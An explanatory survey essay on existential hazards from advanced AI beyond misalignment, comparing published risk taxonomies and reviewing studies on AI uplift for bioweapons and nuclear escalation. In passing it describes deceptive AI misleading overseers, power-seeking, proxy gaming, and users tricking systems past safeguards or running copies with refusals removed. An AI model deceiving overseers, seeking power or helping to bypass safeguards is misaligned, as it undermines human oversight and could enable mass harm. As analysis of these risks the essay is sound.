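# Existential hazards from advanced AI other than misalignment, and how they are compared

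## What is an existential hazard, and what remains when misalignment is set aside?

An existential hazard is something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Large asteroids and nuclear arsenals are familiar candidates, and since the early 2000s philosophers and computer scientists have paid growing attention to advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the discussion about AI has centred on misalignment, the possibility that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. But a system that follows its instructions perfectly could also do enormous damage, either because people give it terrible orders or because many harmless orders add up to a result nobody wanted. Apart from misalignment, the dangers researchers most often name are weapons made or controlled with AI, dependence on machines so deep that people can no longer govern themselves, the decay of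 a society's ability to form true beliefs, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the permanent entrenchment of one set of values.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local, or global, which means affecting all of humankind. Intensity is either endurable, which means the victims can recover or cope, or terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom classed even a worldwide Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from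 it, and he excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for a similar reason.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the scale of scope across generations, so that an existential risk now had to crush the prospects of all or almost all future generations. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys a species' potential and Ord therefore didn't need to mention it separately.

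In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. An engineered virus could cause the first of these, extinction. Bostrom describes a virus with long latency and high mortality, which carriers could spread widely before anyone fell ill.

In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but never rebuild civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a catastrophe that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so thoroughly that people remain foragers for ever. One would expect survivors to rebuild in time, so the claim that they never would needs an argument. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a fallen civilisation might already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, leaving its successors without the means to rebuild.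 He added that surviving technical records would make recovery easier.

A permanent dystopia counts as an existential hazard, even if it kills no one, because nobody can escape it. Ord's example is "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes power over the whole globe and forces people into extremely constrained lives. Bostrom had earlier described how AI could lead to a similar outcome while working exactly as its owners wish. A small group that controlled the first superintelligent machine could choose its goals, and the whole future might then reflect that group's peculiar values.

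To examine how permanent a dystopia must be to count as an existential catastrophe, Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow. If a free future is worth V and life under the regime is worth almost nothing, the takeover cuts the future's expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, from roughly V to roughly 0.01V. The best possible future is still worth V, so if "potential" meant the value of the best possible future, humanity would have lost none of it. Greaves concludes that a definition in terms of potential makes sense only if potential means something like expected value. This reading also makes the concept usable, because people living just after a takeover could not know for certain that it would last, but they could judge that it very probably would.

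### Catastrophe, hazard and risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which recovery remains possible. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. That paper reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the panel's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, use the loss of at least a tenth of the world's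 population, or about 800 million people, though they admit the figure is arbitrary.

COVID-19 shows how far a million deaths falls short of an existential catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6 to 20 million people, at least six times the Delphi study's threshold, yet that was only around 0.1% of the world's population, and civilisation went on. Even a much higher toll would not settle whether a catastrophe was existential. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history. Today that 1% would be about 80 million people, and whether the 99% war was an existential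 catastrophe would depend on what they and their descendants could rebuild.

Some surveys blur this distinction. The top level of Saeri and colleagues' severity scale includes both a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", though they concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. An expert who calls an outcome "catastrophic" on such a scale may mean a disaster that people would recover from within a decade or a permanent tyranny.

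Hazard and risk also differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. The risk depends on other things too, which they express in a formula borrowed from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. In a chemical plant, the hazard is the toxic material, the exposure is the number of people living nearby, and the vulnerability is their lack of protection. Managers can reduce the risk by using a milder chemical, building far from town or handing out protective clothing. Similarly, if an AI system could design pathogens, fewer people would die if vaccine makers could respond faster, even if the system stayed just as capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by people's ability to cope with the damage. For an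 existential catastrophe that ability is zero by definition, so the formula gives an infinite risk. This result is better read as a warning against relying on repair afterwards than as an actual measurement of risk.

Risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. Much of what people say about advanced AI is similarly uncertain, and later evidence may show that some of the feared mechanisms could never have worked.

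### Misalignment, and a test for what lies beyond it

In 2002, Bostrom gave an early illustration of misalignment in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two of the mechanisms behind such fears. Developers may train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a very capable system may push the stand-in to extremes at the expense of the real aim. Power also helps with almost any goal, so a system built to accomplish many things has a reason to acquire it, which could make the system harder to control. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls misaligned power-seeking the most discussed source of existential risk from AI.

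A hazard is separate from misalignment if it would remain even if every AI system did what its operator intended. The operator is whoever sets the system's task, such as a company, an army or one person. Progress in making systems obedient cannot remove these hazards.

If a man who wants to kill as many people as he can asks an AI system to help him design a pathogen, and the system obeys, the danger remains. Obedience makes it worse, since an unreliable assistant might have botched the work. A well-aligned system would arguably refuse, and developers do train systems to refuse such requests. But a system that refuses is following its developer's wishes over its user's, and this protects nobody if the murderer can run his own copy with the refusals removed. Whether this is misalignment depends on whose intentions count. When a user tricks a system past its developer's safeguards, the user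 intended the result and the developer did not. If the test is what the operator intended, meaning the person who set the task, the case falls outside misalignment. Saeri and colleagues separated attacks in which a person uses AI from "dangerous capabilities", which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, but they accepted that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

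A dictator with an obedient AI system poses a different kind of threat. He tells it to watch the population and pick out dissidents, and it does so accurately. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* describes a stable totalitarianism of this sort, in which a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else for a very long time. Such rulers may sincerely believe they are doing right. Bostrom imagined an intolerant world government acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, and its rulers would also want obedient AI.

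An existential hazard can also arise without anyone intending harm. Millions of firms, offices and households could each hand a task to a system that does it well and cheaply. Every request would be reasonable and every system would comply, but in the end nobody would need human work and few people would remember how to do it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this enfeeblement, in which know-how erodes until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern" and depends completely on machines. No operator could prevent this alone, because a firm that kept its human staff would probably lose business to firms that did not.

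The question about operators determines whether a danger falls outside misalignment, but not whether it is existential. If a poisoner killed a thousand people with the help of a chatbot that followed instructions, the crime would be terrible but would fall far short of Bostrom's definition. To show that a hazard is existential, one must also explain why the damage would be permanent.

### Misuse, accident and structure

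Hazards from a murderer, a dictator and an idle population call for different remedies. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers terms for distinguishing them. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on stopping a malicious user or correcting a careless engineer. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions.

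Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, still disputed by historians, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. AI might help one state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, fearing that it could lose them all, would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI. In such situations, they argue, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the risk, much as removing one skier does little to make an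 avalanche-prone slope safer.

Under this division, the murderer and the dictator are cases of misuse, and the idle population is a structural case. Misalignment falls under accidents, along with simpler failures such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Assuming that every system does what its operator intended therefore rules out malfunctions as well as misalignment, but it doesn't rule out recklessness. A general who orders a system to fire on any radar warning may start a war by mistake even if the system obeys him perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scheme, with chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks.

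Real events often fit more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, while their new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. The final seconds alone make the crash look like an accident, but the pressure on the engineers in the preceding months makes it look like a structural failure. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse, while the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call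 the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

### When every system is slightly misaligned

The test is hardest to apply when no system disobeys in a way its operator would notice. Suppose AI systems that run companies, edit the news and advise ministers follow their instructions almost perfectly, but slightly favour whatever is easiest to measure, such as quarterly revenue, clicks or approval ratings. No single error is bad enough to make anyone switch a system off, and organisations that rely on the systems outcompete the rest. Over several decades, people lose control of the economy and the state.

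*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* describes something close to this, which it calls value erosion and lists separately from misaligned power-seeking. In value erosion, competition shapes the future so strongly that humanity ends up "essentially powerless" without ever explicitly losing control to AI systems. Bostrom described a similar slow decline in 2002 and warned that people might be unable to stop it once it had begun.

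One way to apply the test is to suppose that engineers correct all the small errors. If competition would still push people aside, the danger is structural and misalignment only hastens it. If people with fully faithful advisers would instead see what was happening and agree to stop it, the small errors were decisive. There are reasons to expect some of each. Better advice would help every operator understand the problem, but each would still face rivals with good reasons to keep automating, and advice alone would not give them a way to hold one another to an agreement. Gradual displacement therefore counts as a hazard other than misalignment only to the extent that it would continue without the errors, and nobody yet knows how much of it would.

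Some philosophers also question whether displacement must be a catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" broadly, to include any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Greaves argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a contrasting case in which machines that lack consciousness inherit a rich and capable civilisation, arguably leaving nobody to enjoy it.

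## Which hazards do the published lists name, and where do they differ?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper puts misalignment and other dangers in a single list of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Four of them would remain even if every AI system did what its operator intended, and the other four are ways in which systems might fail to do so.

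The remaining four are weaponisation, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in. Weaponisation means using AI to build weapons, such as new chemical agents, or to control them, as in automated command of nuclear missiles. Enfeeblement occurs when people depend on machines and lose know-how and self-government as a result. Eroded epistemics means damage to how a society forms its beliefs, which occurs when governments and parties use AI to tailor disinformation to each listener or to inflame crowds. Value lock-in occurs when whoever controls the strongest systems enforces a narrow set of values through surveillance and censorship, or when several groups settle into a bad arrangement that none of them can leave.

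Proxy misspecification, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking all concern misalignment or loss of control. A misspecified proxy is a flawed stand-in for what people want. Emergent functionality is the appearance of abilities or goals that a system's designers did not expect and may discover only after release. A deceptive system misleads its overseers because that helps it reach its goals, much as Volkswagen's engines cut their emissions only during tests. Power-seeking is the pursuit of power as a means to other goals.

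The categories overlap somewhat. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate proxy misspecification with systems whose well-meant targets led people into conspiracy theories, which is also an example of eroded epistemics. Their weaponisation category includes an automated retaliation system that accidentally starts a major war, though some such accidents would be malfunctions. They discuss concentration of power, which many later authors treat as a separate hazard, only under value lock-in, where they report an argument that the growing cost of computing and data will leave the strongest systems under the control of a few groups.

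### Sorting by cause, actor or outcome

A year after their flat list, Hendrycks and Mazeika, now with Woodside, sorted the dangers by cause in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The four categories are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm. In an AI race, competition pushes armies and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents at the institutions that build or run AI, such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous system by mistake. The last category, rogue AIs, covers misaligned systems.

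This scheme regroups several of the 2022 hazards. It splits weaponisation in two, with bioterrorism under malicious use, and autonomous weapons under the AI race because generals may feel forced to adopt them. Enfeeblement becomes one result of competition between companies. Propaganda and the concentration of power go under malicious use because somebody intends them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, also sorts risks by cause. It describes mostly the same dangers as Hendrycks and colleagues but disagrees about what causes them. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, it counts the concentration of power as systemic, meaning that it emerges from many decisions, even if no single actor planned it. Epistemic erosion, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement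 fall into the same group. Hendrycks and colleagues give competition its own category, while Grey and Segerie treat it as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe.

The nearest thing to an official list is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which had guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Four of its eight sections on risks concern malicious use: criminal content (such as scams), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The other four cover unreliable systems, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. The report covers "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whether or not they are existential, and drops subjects that the 2025 edition included, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Some of the eight risks, such as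 fraud, do serious harm without threatening humanity's future.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorts hazards partly by who would cause them. He asks the reader to imagine advanced AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, that appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country itself was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, and whether a dictator or a rogue company controlled it. These questions correspond, in order, to his categories of autonomy risks, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. Even a peaceful country might put everyone else out of work or concentrate wealth, which he calls economic disruption, or change the world so fast that societies became unstable, which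 he calls indirect effects. Amodei separates terrorists, who want to destroy, from tyrants, who want to rule, while Hendrycks and colleagues put both under malicious use.

Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024) classifies existential catastrophes by how they turn out, excluding those that result from a takeover by misaligned AI. Martin wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing extreme suffering. A catastrophe counts as war if AI-driven war kills everyone, and as decay if people die out because of AI weapons used outside a war or because AI has made civilisation fragile. It counts as totalitarianism if people survive under a permanent social order that is plainly horrible. Martin uses "non-anthropocentric disaster" for a permanent order that looks acceptable but falls far short of what the future could have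 been. The same AI-designed pathogen, with the same death toll, would therefore count as war if an army released it and as decay if a cult did.

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on the blog Cold Takes (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left out problems that AI would only make happen sooner and kept those in which early choices could change the future durably and dramatically. Besides misaligned AI, he named power imbalances, the early applications of AI, new life forms, persistent policies and norms, and the speed of development. He traced power imbalances to the speed of progress. If AI compressed hundreds of years of research into a few months, a country with a lead of a few months would have technology centuries ahead of everyone else's.

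### What each list leaves out

The table shows where each list places a hazard. A dash means the list has no entry for that hazard, although the surrounding text may mention it.

| Hazard | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Hendrycks and colleagues | Karnofsky | Martin | Amodei | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Weaponisation | Malicious use; AI race | Power imbalances (briefly) | War; decay | Misuse for destruction | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
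| Enfeeblement | Enfeeblement | AI race | – | Decay | – | Human autonomy |
| Eroded epistemics | Eroded epistemics | Malicious use | Early applications | Decay | – | Influence and manipulation |
| Concentration of power | Value lock-in | Malicious use | Power imbalances | Totalitarianism | Misuse for seizing power | – |
| Value lock-in | Value lock-in | Malicious use | Persistent policies and norms; new life forms | Totalitarianism; non-anthropocentric disasters | – | – |
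| Economic disruption | Enfeeblement | AI race | Persistent policies and norms (briefly) | Decay | Economic disruption | Labour market impacts |
| Digital minds | – | – | New life forms | Non-anthropocentric disasters (not analysed) | – | – |
| Misalignment | Four entries | Rogue AIs | Misaligned AI | Excluded | Autonomy risks | Loss of control |

Weaponisation is the only hazard besides misalignment that nearly every author discusses at length. The exception is Karnofsky, who mentions weapons only when remarking that AI might spread too widely, and who repeats Bostrom's worry that home biology kits could one day let anyone with basic training kill millions.

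Digital minds get the least attention in these lists. Karnofsky uses the term for both AI systems and simulated people. They might be conscious, and someone could copy them billions of times. If each copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win every election. Someone might also engineer billions of them to support one ideology, or create digital minds that suffer greatly. Martin names the suffering of conscious AI as a possible disaster but leaves it out of his analysis, along with animal suffering and the lock-in of merely adequate values. He marks the plausibility and severity of all three with question marks because the ratings depend on moral assumptions, such as how much weight to give to suffering. Grey and Segerie discuss the suffering of artificial minds in an optional note.

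Amodei gives economic disruption its own heading, as do Bengio and colleagues, but the other authors treat it as part of something else. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe people losing their economic relevance as a step towards enfeeblement. Karnofsky mentions unemployment as a reason to consider new welfare programmes in advance, but questions how large the problem will be. Economic disruption is an existential hazard only if it leads to a permanent loss of political power or some other irreversible harm.

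The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no section on concentration of power, war or value lock-in. In a foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, writes that the edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but only the first two have sections. A government that used the contents page as a checklist could prepare for cyberattacks and pandemics but overlook the risk of an AI-assisted dictatorship.

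Martin's decision tree has branches for extinction and for a permanent social order, but none for a collapse after which survivors never rebuild, which was one of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe. Martin knew that lists tend to miss hazards. In an earlier survey by Clarke and colleagues, researchers divided their probability among five named scenarios and "Other", and the median for "Other" was 20%. Their written explanations mentioned failures of automated infrastructure and a slow erosion of values, and Martin built much of his decay category from these.

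### One coup under many names

Suppose a defence minister commands thousands of armed drones run by an AI system that obeys him perfectly. He uses them to arrest the rest of the government, and broadcasts forged statements in which his prisoners resign. He then has AI watch every citizen for signs of resistance, and ten years later he is still in power.

Suppose a minister seizes power in a coup using the army's autonomous drones and AI-generated forgeries. On the 2022 list, the drones come under weaponisation, the forgeries under eroded epistemics, and the regime under value lock-in if nobody can ever remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the coup malicious use, but if the army bought the drones only because a neighbouring country had them, the AI race contributed too. Grey and Segerie class autonomous weapons as misuse and concentrated power as a systemic risk, so the coup fits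 both categories. It clearly fits Amodei's category of misuse for seizing power. Martin's classification depends on how the coup ends. It would be totalitarianism if the regime was permanent and cruel, a non-anthropocentric disaster if it was permanent and fairly mild, and outside Martin's tree if the minister's heirs eventually lost power.

All of these labels are correct. The coup has a cause, a person who carries it out and a result, and lists that sort by different ones of these will group the same hazards differently. The choice usually depends on the list's purpose. Grey and Segerie say they sort by cause to find where someone could intervene, whereas sorting by outcome is more useful for judging how bad a catastrophe would be.

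Adding up probabilities from different lists can count the same scenario twice, such as a coup in which a leader misuses AI to establish a tyranny. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a permanent AI-enabled tyranny and a 2% chance to catastrophic misuse by a person in power. The chance that at least one of them happens is 4% if the two never occur together, but only 2% if every such misuse leads to tyranny and every tyranny begins that way.

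Many published lists have overlapping categories and use terms inconsistently. For *The AI Risk Repository*, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) screened nearly 8,000 records, took suggestions from experts, and extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Slattery and colleagues found few taxonomies whose categories exclude one another, and found that people use one name for different risks and different names for one risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on its citizens. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI, but the European Union's AI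 Act applies the phrase to models that could cause large-scale harm. Martin uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, including collapses that nobody intended.

Slattery and colleagues responded by classifying each risk twice. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy records the kind of harm and has seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The minister's coup clearly fits one causal description, an intentional human act after deployment, but it falls under at least three subdomains: disinformation and surveillance, weapons and mass harm, and the centralisation of power.

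Separating cause from effect in this way helps, but about a fifth of the coded risks still ended up in an "Other" category because their cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and machines, as the cause of enfeeblement is supposed to. The repository also covers risks from plagiarism to pandemics, so some subdomains include risks of very different severity. The one for power includes any unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so both a world dictatorship and a modest rise in inequality would fit it. The number of frameworks that mention a risk also doesn't show how dangerous it is. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of them, or about two of the 74, which may be more because the subject is new than because it was judged unimportant.

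### Two attempts at a stricter order

In August 2025 Ze Shen Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed describing risks by their properties. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each receives a value on seven dimensions:

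- intent, or whether anyone means to cause the harm;
- competency, or whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing;
- entity, or whether humans, AI systems or both act;
- polarity, or whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm;
- linearity, or whether a simple chain of events leads to it, as opposed to feedback loops and cascades;
- reach, or whether it spreads to outsiders;
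- order, or whether it is a direct effect of AI or the consequence of some earlier effect.

The values Chin allows for the seven dimensions permit 192 different profiles, but the profiles still group very different dangers together. Chin classifies weapons of mass destruction as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order, and names AI-enabled authoritarian surveillance as another risk with similar dimensions. The two do share these features, but an epidemic caused by such a weapon kills people quickly, while a police state may kill hardly anyone and last for generations. The seven dimensions leave out duration and severity, which matter most for an existential hazard.

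The minister's coup also fits awkwardly here. Its dimensions would place it beside biological weapons. But Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile, in which military officers overthrew an elected government, as the historical precedent for sudden loss of control, meaning a takeover by AI itself. The coup is a reasonable example of how quickly an established order can fall, but its actors were human, and sudden loss of control is the only risk in the set whose actor is an AI.

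Some of the values are also doubtful. Chin defines internalised harm as harm that falls mostly on those directly involved in the activity, but applies the term to weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making it. For gradual loss of control, Chin lists competency as variable in the text but as competent in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that the paper assigns no probabilities or severities. The framework helps match a risk to general kinds of remedy, such as screening customers when the harm is intentional. It does not remove the overlap between hazards, because it describes them without drawing boundaries between them. The MIT team added the framework to its repository in December 2025.

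*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2025 by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, does try to draw boundaries. It covers only events in which all or almost all humans are killed, and divides them into five categories. The first is unintentional omnicide, where no intent to kill lay behind the event. The other four are omnicides intended by states, institutions, individuals and AI itself. Every omnicide must fit at least one category, and one that fits several is assigned to the first of them in this order.

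The rule makes scenarios easier to count, because each gets exactly one label. But it assigns that label by convention, and the underlying categories still overlap. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, governments send soldiers against rebellious robotics companies, and one desperate company releases a pathogen that kills most people. They count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant only some of the victims to die, so a reader who traced the violence back to the governments could assign the story to states instead. In their unintentional story, machines take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels until people starve, but they also kill human protesters as pests along the way. If the taxonomy were used to compare how likely the categories are, the order of the questions would inflate the early ones.

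The taxonomy's larger limitation is its scope. Critch and Tsimerman explicitly exclude extinction through falling birth rates and every ethical problem other than omnicide. The taxonomy therefore omits bloodless coups, however long the resulting regime lasts, as well as value lock-in and the enfeeblement of a population that survives. They could make their categories exhaustive because deaths are comparatively easy to define. Nobody has produced an equally sharp test for when a society has permanently lost the ability to govern itself, so a taxonomy that covered those outcomes would need a judgement about permanence before it could classify them.

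## Could weapons built or controlled with AI end humanity?

Weapons appear on nearly every list of AI hazards, but a weapon can kill millions of people without threatening humanity's future. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the name "catastrophic tools" for the argument that AI could lead to a weapon that does threaten it. The reasoning is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them. AI Impacts also lists two replies. People may develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and weapons that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

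Killing everyone is very hard. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. A weapon that didn't cause extinction could still be an existential hazard if it caused a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

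### More people able to make a pathogen

Someone who wanted to kill on an enormous scale with a biological weapon would have to obtain materials, produce a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious, and release it before the police noticed. The disease would then have to spread faster than doctors could identify it and governments could isolate the sick. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach people on remote islands and in communities that had shut themselves off.

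AI would help someone planning a biological attack mainly by supplying knowledge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how language models could gather expert knowledge about deadly pathogens and guide a user through the work, and how AI might help create pathogens that are deadlier and more transmissible than natural ones. Without such help, an attacker needs years of training or a team of specialists, any of whom might refuse or go to the authorities. Even with good advice, the attacker still needs equipment, materials, practical skill and secrecy, and advice does little to help a disease reach isolated islands.

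One malevolent person may nevertheless be enough, because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Killing a thousand times as many people with bombs takes roughly a thousand times as many bombs, but an epidemic can grow from a few infections. Until now, very few people have been able to cause a pandemic, and hardly any of them have wanted to. If AI makes many more people able to cause one, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will want to.

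Suppose that N people are capable of an attack and that each has an independent chance p of attempting one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people are capable of an attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting one in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is about 1%. If AI increases the number of capable people to 10,000 and each is still just as likely to act, the yearly chance rises to about 9.5%. The chance of at least one attempt in ten years rises from about 9.5% to 63%.

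These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the newly capable people are as likely to attack as those who already had the ability. They might be more likely to, since long scientific training excludes some unstable people and gives the rest careers they would not want to lose. They might also be less competent. More importantly, the formula gives only the chance of an attempt, and most attempts would probably fail or cause a local outbreak. If one attempt in a thousand led to an existential catastrophe, the wider access in the example would produce a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

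### What experiments with novices have found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off for the study. The other half had only the internet.

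Access to AI did not help people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

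That range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI made 1.4 times as many people capable of an attack, the yearly chance in the example above would rise from 1% to 1.4%, a much smaller increase than if the number of capable people grew tenfold.

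The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of an attack. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to buy materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the trial probably made AI look less useful than it now is. It used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far stronger. Many participants struggled to assemble DNA because the models gave them incorrect sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier systems could do.

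Novices gain much more when the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

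The two results are consistent if AI gives novices the knowledge they need but they still lack practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to handle a delicate sample. The lack of practical skill could become less of a barrier if AI gets better at demonstrating techniques, or if laboratories automate more of the handling. The evidence so far supports a modest gain for novices in the laboratory and a large one on written tasks. Neither study measured how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill and might benefit more.

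### Advice and automation in a nuclear crisis

AI could contribute to a nuclear war that ends humanity even if nobody intends that outcome. In one scenario, a government adds AI to the systems that watch for attacks, analyse intelligence or draw up military options. During a crisis, the system produces an alarming assessment or recommends a forceful response, and leaders with only minutes to decide accept it. Their rival, which may use similar systems, retaliates, and a limited exchange becomes a general war. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) identifies the resulting famine as a possible cause of extinction. It also warns that an uncontrolled AI arms race between two nuclear states would make a first strike more likely.

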